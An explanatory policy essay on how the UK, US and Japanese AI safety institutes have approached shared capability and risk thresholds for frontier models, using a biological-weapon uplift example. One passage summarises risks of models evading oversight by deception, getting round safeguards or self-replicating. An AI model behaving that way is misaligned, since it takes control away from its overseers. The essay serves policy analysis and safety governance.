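# Shared risk thresholds among AI safety institutes and the pre-release reviews they are meant to trigger

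## What a capability threshold is and who would apply it

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which some action is due, such as a closer review of the model, extra safeguards, or a halt to its release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 27 governments and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, are responsible for much of the technical work.

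Suppose a company has trained a model but not released it. In a trial, novices with the model's help got noticeably further with the tasks involved in making a known biological weapon than novices with only internet search. Researchers call this gap *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model, compared with a stated *baseline* (here, internet search). The testers had used prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the model's full ability, a step called *elicitation*. The company has *safeguards* ready (refusals, filters, monitoring, limits on who gets access), but nobody outside the company has tried to break them. Whom must the company tell, and does anyone else have the right to test the model or stop its release?

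In Britain the company may make all three decisions itself. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. They include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of any statutory power to access a model, and of any power to restrict or halt its deployment. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 lets the federal government designate a "covered frontier model" and ask to examine it before release.

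California goes somewhat further, with a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents, but a worrying test result on an unreleased model does not clearly count as one. In November 2026, giving state officials the power to order an emergency shutdown was still only a recommendation from Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it is poorly suited to a model that has not been released.

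### Four kinds of threshold

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) noted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the definition in official use had dropped the word "today's" before "most advanced models", so the frontier moves as models improve. Their examples were GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra, none of which would qualify now. The UK institute, AISI, similarly explained that in its first year it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without becoming any less able to help a novice, and a threshold that applies only to frontier models will eventually stop covering it.

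**Compute thresholds.** The crudest threshold is an amount of training computation. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold ten times higher. The great advantage of this method is that a developer can forecast the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test. But as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a compute threshold may exclude small models with dangerous abilities while giving evaluators too many large, harmless ones to test.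 Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. For the company in the example, it would show that the model is worth examining, but not what the model can do in biology.

An example of a capability threshold, close to one of the Forum's, is a model being able to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Testers can examine an ability like that fairly directly, which they cannot do with risk. But such tests miss the factors outside the model that affect risk. Koessler and colleagues list the number of malicious actors, their capacity and willingness to use the model, and how well society has prepared. A model has the same capability whether it is behind strict access controls or free for anyone to download, but the risk is very different. Koessler and colleagues also observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether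 an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. A company that does this may, without noticing, set its threshold for cyberattacks at a very different level of risk from its threshold for biology.

A **risk threshold** is an amount of harm, or of added probability of harm, that somebody has judged too much. Aviation has used such thresholds for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold of the form that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. A limit like this directly addresses the harm people care about, and regulators could apply one scale to both cyber and biological risks. But nobody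 can estimate these probabilities well for AI, which lacks the failure data and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators have.

**Outcome-based thresholds.** A developer can instead name an outcome it regards as intolerable, such as a biological attack by a small group with little training, and list the scenarios that would lead to it. Testers then ask whether the model could uniquely enable one of them. The Forum, which cites Meta's framework of February 2025 for this approach, values it because the scenarios stay the same while the many uses of a general-purpose model change. But because the test requires unique help, a new model passes if an older or rival model already gives the same help, however dangerous both are. The test also misses any scenario the developer did not think of.

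Most developers use capability thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues think that is right for now, provided the thresholds are based on an idea of acceptable risk. Their procedure starts with a risk threshold, which is a limit on how much risk to accept. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold.

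An example with invented numbers illustrates how demanding this procedure is. Suppose *n* people a year attempt a biological attack, and the model raises each one's chance of success by *u*. As long as these chances are small, the yearly probability of at least one success rises by roughly *n* × *u*. If a government will accept an added probability of one in 10,000 a year and believes that 20 people will try, the tolerable uplift is one in 200,000 per person. If it believes that two will try, the tolerable uplift is one in 20,000. The result changes tenfold depending on a guess about intentions, and no trial with volunteers could detect an uplift of either size. The written threshold therefore has to use coarser terms. The risk estimate can help decide where to set the threshold but can't settle it alone, as Koessler and colleagues also conclude.

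They also worry that a numerical limit rewards whoever produces a low estimate. But a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once its product is finished, that the risk was acceptable all along. They regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set the limit. The Commons committee similarly holds that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. Scientists at three institutes could agree on how to measure uplift without having the authority to decide how much is acceptable.

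### Review triggers, red lines and company rules

None of the four kinds determines what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The capability in the example, help for a novice with a known biological weapon, could be worded the same way in two thresholds with different consequences. If crossing the threshold means that a government body examines the model, it is a *review trigger*, and the examination is a *pre-release review*. If crossing it forbids release, either outright or until stated safeguards are in place, it is a *red line*.

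Like a conditional red line, a company's own rule for adding safeguards may hold back a launch until protections are ready, but the company wrote the rule, judges whether the model has met it, and can rewrite it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy in its original 2024 survey used capability thresholds. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes recent releases that crossed developers' thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The companies strengthened security and deployment protections under their own frameworks and still released the models.

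Developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026), the MPs collected evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds and still judge their own systems. Two companies could get the same result in the novice trial and reach opposite decisions while each followed its own policy.

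Public debate often confuses different kinds of threshold, and the technical literature is also inconsistent. Koessler and colleagues first describe capability thresholds as abilities beyond which a system poses too much risk, which sounds like a red line, but later define them as points at which additional safety measures become necessary. They also note that OpenAI, in its 2023 framework, called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". A reader who learns that a model has "crossed a threshold" may reasonably conclude that it is too dangerous to sell, even if the developer has only added another filter. The opposite mistake is to treat a completed government review as official permission to sell the model.

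Other industries use separate thresholds for separate functions. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators in many industries must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Governments could do something similar with AI by setting a lower threshold for bringing in testers and a higher one for barring release.

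A good reason to keep the review trigger separate from the red line is that a false alarm does less harm at the trigger. It only adds some testing time for the developer, so the trigger can be set low and based on vague evidence, whereas a false alarm at the red line blocks a product. If one threshold serves both purposes, the developer has a strong incentive to contest the test result, and the government has a strong incentive to set the threshold high to avoid that dispute.

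### The British, American and Japanese institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, groups the three institutes together because they are technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They test and advise, but a developer does not need a licence from any of them before release.

The UK announced its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the Commons committee that reported on it in November 2026 scrutinises a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests that its parent department has changed too. Developers give it models before deployment under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 the AI minister confirmed that it was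 testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this access, but stress that it depends on developers' goodwill. The institute does not seem to want a different role, saying in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The Commons committee would give the power to delay or prohibit deployment to a separate regulator, which does not yet exist.

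The US institute, also announced in November 2023, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change presumably follows from a presidential order telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

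The centre's work has changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That duty is awkward for a body that might negotiate a common threshold with two of those governments. Control of the centre may also be moving. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from October 2026 that three of the centre's senior officials would go to work under White House officials.

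Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute has kept its English name. IAPS describes both its standards work and that of the American institute as light-touch development of standardised procedures.

### The position in December 2026

There is no public record of Britain, the United States and Japan jointly agreeing on a threshold and putting it into force. This is strong evidence that no such threshold exists, but not proof, because a classified understanding would leave no public record, and the American cyber threshold of 2026 is classified.

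The three institutes do share guidance on method. They and seven other members belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance, which covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, comparability between evaluations, elicitation, and the conduct and tracking of tests. The guidance might help British and Japanese testers obtain comparable scores for the company's model, but somebody would still need to decide which score should trigger a review or block the release.

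Leaders have not made that decision. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in a meeting on 9 November 2026 that led to a call from Paris for independent assessments and better incident reporting. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's Sanae Takaichi stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. At the end of the month, Britain's Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, to be agreed at the G20 summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four proposed safeguards as human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None specifies a level of capability or risk at which a developer would have to stop.

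## How the UK, the US and Japan have approached shared thresholds

### What ministers agreed in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Britain, the United States and Japan signed it. China took part in the day's discussions but did not sign.

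Near the end of the statement, the ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They would also define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. None of the signatories promised to adopt a threshold, and the statement sets out no steps for a government to take when a model crosses one.

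The UK government described the result more boldly in a press release the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' statement never calls the thresholds "shared". The British reading is fair, since the ministers wrote as "we" and planned to work together, but a signatory could set a threshold alone and keep it secret without breaching the statement.

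In paragraph 1.3, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. This describes a danger but falls well short of a testable threshold.

The ministers left "meaningfully" undefined, so governments could disagree about what counts. In the previous section's example, a company's model helped novices get further than internet search did. One government could call that meaningful help. Another could reply that the new model adds nothing, because an older model that anyone can download for free already gives the same help. The statement doesn't specify which baseline to use or how much uplift is enough, so it can't settle the dispute.

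"Non-state actors" is also a broad group, which includes both a lone person with no training and a well-funded organisation that employs biologists. A model may help one far more than the other, since advice that saves a specialist months of work may be useless to a novice who cannot follow it. The company's trial included only novices and covered only making a weapon, so it would leave much of paragraph 1.3 unexamined. The sentence does not cover state weapons programmes, although the ministers did affirm the importance of acting consistently with the conventions on chemical and biological weapons.

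Paragraph 1.4 concerns models that evade human oversight, including by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or through "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies and changes itself without explicit human approval. The ministers referred to a "capability or propensity" to do this, and including propensity makes testing harder. A capability is what a model can do when someone tries to elicit it, while a propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. If a tester coaxes a model into deceiving people, that shows it can deceive them but is weak evidence that it would do so unprompted. The ministers seem to have been less certain about this risk, because they called for more data on models that can act with little supervision.

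Neither paragraph mentions cyberattacks. That omission looks odd now, given that the American threshold of 2026 is about exactly that.

The statement also assigns the job of identifying thresholds to governments, working with companies and outside experts. The safety institutes' role, set out in a different paragraph, is to share best practices and evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. The ministers named no body to draft the thresholds.

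### What the companies promised

A day earlier, sixteen companies had signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These are also voluntary but much more specific. Each company would publish a safety framework by the French summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explaining how it had chosen them, and giving examples of intolerable situations. It would also monitor how close its models were to crossing these thresholds.

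Under the commitments, a company whose model reached a threshold would develop or deploy it further only if it judged that the risk remaining after mitigations would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation could achieve that, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the press release that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The companies had thus accepted something like a conditional limit on release. The governments were aiming to set a lower threshold, at the point where a model would be dangerous without safeguards. A model with good safeguards could therefore exceed the governments' threshold but not the company's.

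The two could have worked well together. A government threshold would have let outsiders know when to start examining a model, and the company would then have had to show them that its safeguards brought the risk back down. Without one, the company decides both when its model has become dangerous and whether its safeguards are good enough.

Governments had a small part in the companies' process. Developers were to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", their home governments, meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. Nine of the sixteen companies that signed are headquartered in the United States and none in Britain or Japan, so neither Britain nor Japan had even this consultative role.

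Other terms are more flexible. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the change publicly. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, and a company could satisfy that by stating that no outsider does. The commitments still produced results. By the time of the Paris summit, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published frameworks with thresholds, and METR later counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The thresholds differ from one company to the next.

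### What the governments had by the Paris summit

The most substantial government work on thresholds went through the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. OECD staff and researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what thresholds should look like. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 invited experts took part. In September and October 2024, they rated their agreement with up to 98 statements on a five-point scale. A public consultation ran alongside the survey.

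The experts mostly agreed about procedure. They thought neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted different thresholds for different purposes, such as deciding whether a model needs closer scrutiny, whether it needs more safeguards, or whether the company may deploy it. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. Most thought a company should disclose publicly when its model crosses a threshold.

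The experts stopped agreeing at about the point where a government would have to write something down. They did not agree on how to justify any specific threshold, how many tiers there should be, or what a company should do after a breach beyond disclosure. The questionnaire also asked whether thresholds should be internationally harmonised, which was the aim at Seoul. Harmonisation is not among the qualities listed in the summary as ones experts generally wanted, though it may still have had considerable support.

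Even the agreement warrants caution. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the questions may have implied that they are. Some participants questioned whether thresholds are suitable without being asked. About seven in ten invitations went to members of the OECD's expert network, who already advise governments on AI policy. The white paper came out in August 2025, six months after the summit for which ministers had wanted proposals.

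At the Paris summit, AISI and the OECD held an expert session on thresholds. The OECD's summary lists participants from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, two civil-society groups and the EU's AI Office. It does not list the American or Japanese institute.

Participants doubted that AI could soon have precise limits like those in aviation, because there is little accident data and the systems can do so many things. Some countered that nuclear power was also a new industry when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good argument against waiting for complete data, although a nuclear plant has one main purpose and a limited number of ways to fail.

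A more technical difficulty was translating a tolerable risk into a level of capability, which developers do in quite different ways. Participants saw common ground in the risks that companies cover, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously. They still warned against groupthink and against applying the same standard of proof to cybercrime and autonomy, since only cybercrime is well documented.

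The summary closes with open questions, including what actions should follow when a model crosses a threshold. The ministers had left that out in Seoul, and at their own deadline nine months later, it was listed as a topic for further research. The summary gives an email address at the British technology department for anyone who wants to help.

### The network of institutes

Ten members, including the British, American and Japanese institutes, launched a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and that suggest solutions. The members also issued a joint statement on risk assessment, and they have tested models together in exercises that compared methods and languages. Like the best-practice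 guidance of July 2026, this work covers how to measure a model but not what result would be too dangerous.

A year later the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the network's name. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" of priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* used the same word and announced that Britain would become the network's coordinator. The network had been a technical body from its launch, and a name with "measurement" and "evaluation" in it describes its work rather well, so the change need not mean that the members gave up on thresholds.

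A network that produces only methods is partly a disappointment, but a common threshold is of little use if two institutes test the same model and get different results. Suppose both agree to review any model that solves half of a set of biology problems. One institute gives the model ten attempts at each problem and counts the best, while the other gives it a single attempt. The model could easily cross the threshold in London and stay below it in Washington. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but repeated their objections to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes.

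So some of the methods have to come early. But methods can always improve, and a government that waits for perfect measurement will never set a threshold. The companies wrote their thresholds while the tests were still crude, which gave them a reason to develop tests for those thresholds. Governments could have done the same by setting a provisional threshold and a date for revising it.

The US has made a similar choice on biology. In May 2026, NIST restarted a task group on chemical and biological security to share insights on measurement and evaluation. The group is part of NIST's AI consortium, which has brought together more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that NIST has not published any record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so it is hard to know what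 the task group did in its previous form.

### How the three institutes differ

IAPS describes research, standards and cooperation as core functions of all three institutes, but the institutes have diverged since 2024, mostly in their funding, whom they answer to, and how much of their work they publish.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the largest of the institutes, has moved closer to the prime minister without gaining any power over developers. When Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed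 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's appointment as both vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and that its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had made other countries keen to learn from it. AISI relies on these agreements and can't insist on testing a model. This weakness showed in September, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models.

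The American institute, which the Trump administration turned from safety towards national security, has had little funding and unstable leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), a report of 8 November, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although the leading developers are in the United States. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the parent institute, has been acting director since.

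The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is unusual for a company whose models the centre tests.

Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That is thin evidence by itself, but it fits the earlier report that three senior officials would go to work under White House officials. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the White House connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They could both be right, but the critics' worry matters more for a shared threshold,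 because British and Japanese officials would need to trust an American test result they could not check.

Speaking to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, raised a different problem. The government is encouraging the largest companies to set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators, and he asked what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that only a government can use classified knowledge of threats in its tests. Another is that a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or end the contract, but this gives government testing less of an advantage under voluntary agreements, because a company can also limit the government's access.

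Japan's institute is the least visible abroad. It has published guides to safety evaluation and to red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes AI research and use, and has no penalties for developers. It is unclear whether companies give the institute models before release, or whether it uses its own threshold for biological or other risks. Most frontier developers are based in another country, so Japanese officials would depend on foreign companies or the other two institutes for early access.

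| | UK AISI | CAISSI (US) | Japan AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Testing and research on advanced AI; no power to set requirements | Standards, voluntary agreements and evaluation of national-security risks | Evaluation guidance and standards; no regulatory powers |
| **Access to unreleased models** | By agreement; in doubt for some models since September 2026 | By agreement, alongside the 2026 executive order on covered frontier models | Unclear |
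| **Stated threshold** | None that binds developers | A classified government threshold for cyber capabilities | Unclear |
| **Who decides on release** | The developer | The developer under voluntary agreements | The developer, as far as the institute is concerned |
| **What it publishes** | Research, evaluation results and best practice | Guidance in the past; no recent research, according to the Associated Press | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |

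IAPS contrasts the American and Japanese work on standards with that of the EU's AI Office, whose standards feed into a wider regulatory process. In such a system, a threshold has legal consequences from the start, whereas the British, American and Japanese institutes would first have to persuade a minister or a company to attach consequences to theirs.

### Why no shared threshold followed

Officials would probably say that the science was not ready, and they would have some grounds for saying so. The ministers in Seoul wrote of the need for more data, and the experts in the survey agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking. In November 2026, AISI wrote to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,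 calls for global action*.

But immature science better explains why a threshold would be coarse than why there would be none. The companies had the same science and the same deadline, and they published thresholds. The American government drew up a cyber threshold in 2026 before the science had settled. And the ministers had only asked for proposals, which could have been tentative.

Politics explains more, but it is a better explanation for why nobody revived the work later than for why no draft was ready by the Paris summit. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before that summit. President Biden, whose administration founded the American institute, had been in office for nearly eight of the almost nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, so the change of president can't be the main reason that no draft was ready. Britain also changed government, in July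 2024, two months after its ministers had helped to negotiate the Seoul statement. The Trump administration wanted its institute to resist burdensome foreign rules, and it might have seen a threshold agreed with foreign governments as one.

Secrecy can't explain the missed deadline either, since the American threshold dates from 2026, but it could explain part of the present silence. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion piece from August, reports that the White House discussed its framework for evaluating cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The columnist defends some of this secrecy because knowing what new models can do helps both attackers and defenders. He also suggests that the government does not yet have much of a method to hide.

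Secrecy may matter more in future because it affects which countries can take part. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, they agreed to improve information sharing, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* also lists plans for interoperable standards and coordinated evaluations. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the important part of a threshold is classified, Japan, which is not in the alliance, would need a separate arrangement to learn what Britain could learn through existing channels. A public threshold for biology would avoid this problem, and the companies' frameworks show that a threshold's wording can be published while the test questions stay private.

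Companies also have a commercial interest in how thresholds are set. Experts in the survey thought that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold. A company that sets its own threshold also benefits from being able to move it. But the record does not show developers simply blocking a common standard. They complained that British and American testing differed, and a shared method would save them work.

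In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for cyber, biological and other dangers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the AI companies would fund the body, the American government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, which would create a red line with legal force. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI gave the plan some support.

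It would also be an American red line. British or Japanese officials might take part in the discussions, but the US government would give the body its authority and the companies it tests would fund it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with a statutory power to block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration. The companies' leaders therefore disagree about who should hold the authority, but they seem to have an interest in a single, predictable examination by a body they can accept. An agreement among three governments is one way to get that, but there are quicker ways.

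American politics is the most convincing of these explanations for the period since 2025. The deadline itself was most likely missed because the Seoul statement gave the drafting to everyone, with no named author and no consequence for failing to deliver, and because the companies' frameworks then filled the gap well enough that no minister had to answer for it.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain is now trying again in a different forum, the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Japan. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. In September 2026, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the heart of that presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He hopes to reach an agreement called the Manchester Compact.

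The G20's clear advantage over the Seoul process is that China is a member. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept a threshold that binds American developers but not Chinese ones. Such a threshold would also leave a gap in protection, since help with a biological weapon is equally dangerous whichever country the model comes from. The disadvantage of the G20 is that the US and China would both have to agree. Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a Politico report of early December, describes a British government caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and increasingly grave warnings from AI companies. One senior figure familiar with the talks spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that the British government is already thinking about going ahead without every country's agreement.

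Some in the British government imagine starting with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, many of which are already under discussion or in development. A formal global agreement on regulation would follow, though the United States, China or both would probably resist it. IBTimes UK reported that AISI was expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, where Burnham takes over the presidency from Trump. Standards that covered only how to conduct tests would extend the existing work of the institutes' network, but it would be new for a standard to include a level of capability at which testing must begin.

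The plan has critics in the UK. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, told a conference that Burnham's four principles needed a lot of work. One person familiar with the preparations said the prime minister's team was still working on them over the weekend before he presented them to MPs. Andrew Strait, who worked at AISI until August, thought fully developed standards would take years.

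The choice of forum could also delay regulation in Britain itself. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own dedicated legislation. The regulator that the Commons committee asked for, with power to delay or prohibit a release, may therefore have to wait for a summit that other countries can stall. The government could argue that a British law passed alone would only encourage developers to keep their models out of Britain, and that argument has been stronger since September. But a country with a threshold already in law would also have something definite to present to the other G20 members.

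Burnham told MPs that November 2027, when the leaders meet in Manchester, would be too late to agree on safeguards. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, expects only something very high-level in Miami, such as a speech. He says the officials who prepare the summit usually meet in December or January and again in March to settle the outline of what leaders will try to agree. A government that wants a capability threshold in the compact would probably need a draft in time for those meetings.

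## How to word a biological threshold

Whoever writes that draft could start from the Seoul statement, in which ministers worried about models that "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. But before a tester can apply that phrase, the drafter has to specify six things: who is getting help, with what task, compared with what baseline, how much help is too much, how severe the harm must be, and whether to take the model's safeguards into account.

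Three large developers have already answered some of these questions for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known weapons and another for novel ones, which Anthropic's reports on individual models call CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "critical capability level" and a lower "tracked" level.

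OpenAI's wording is the oldest of the three. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming. OpenAI still applied the existing framework in its September post, *Path to Astra*, and no replacement seems to have appeared since.

### Six choices for the author

Even "novice" has more than one meaning. Anthropic's CB-1 covers "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI's High level covers anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". A software engineer clearly fits Anthropic's example but arguably not OpenAI's description, so a trial that recruited software engineers would be good evidence about CB-1 but doubtful evidence about High. Google sorts attackers by resources instead. Its biological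 levels concern low- to medium-resourced actors, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and these could include a trained biologist with little money.

For novel weapons, OpenAI assumes that the person getting help is an expert. Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. Neither seems to be describing a state. A government weapons laboratory already employs specialists, so a threshold for states would probably have to be based on how much a model speeds up their work, or on whether it helps produce weapons that the state's own scientists could not design.

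The task named in a threshold can be a single step or the whole route to an attack. OpenAI's High level covers helping someone "create" a known threat, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 requires help to create or obtain a weapon and also to deploy it. In the running example, novices got further with the tasks involved in making a weapon. That result is directly relevant to OpenAI's threshold, but to only part of Anthropic's.

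A whole-route threshold corresponds more closely to the harm, since an attacker who fails at any essential step fails altogether. But no responsible tester can have volunteers carry out the whole route, so someone has to infer from separate steps whether a model crosses the threshold. A single-step threshold is easier to test, but a model may cross it by helping with a step that wasn't holding attackers back.

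A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. A threshold that only describes help to a person would miss this capability.

OpenAI's baseline for the High level is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. For CB-2, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model exactly as helpful as the best chatbot of 2023 could therefore show a large uplift over OpenAI's baseline and none over Anthropic's. Anthropic gives no baseline for CB-1.

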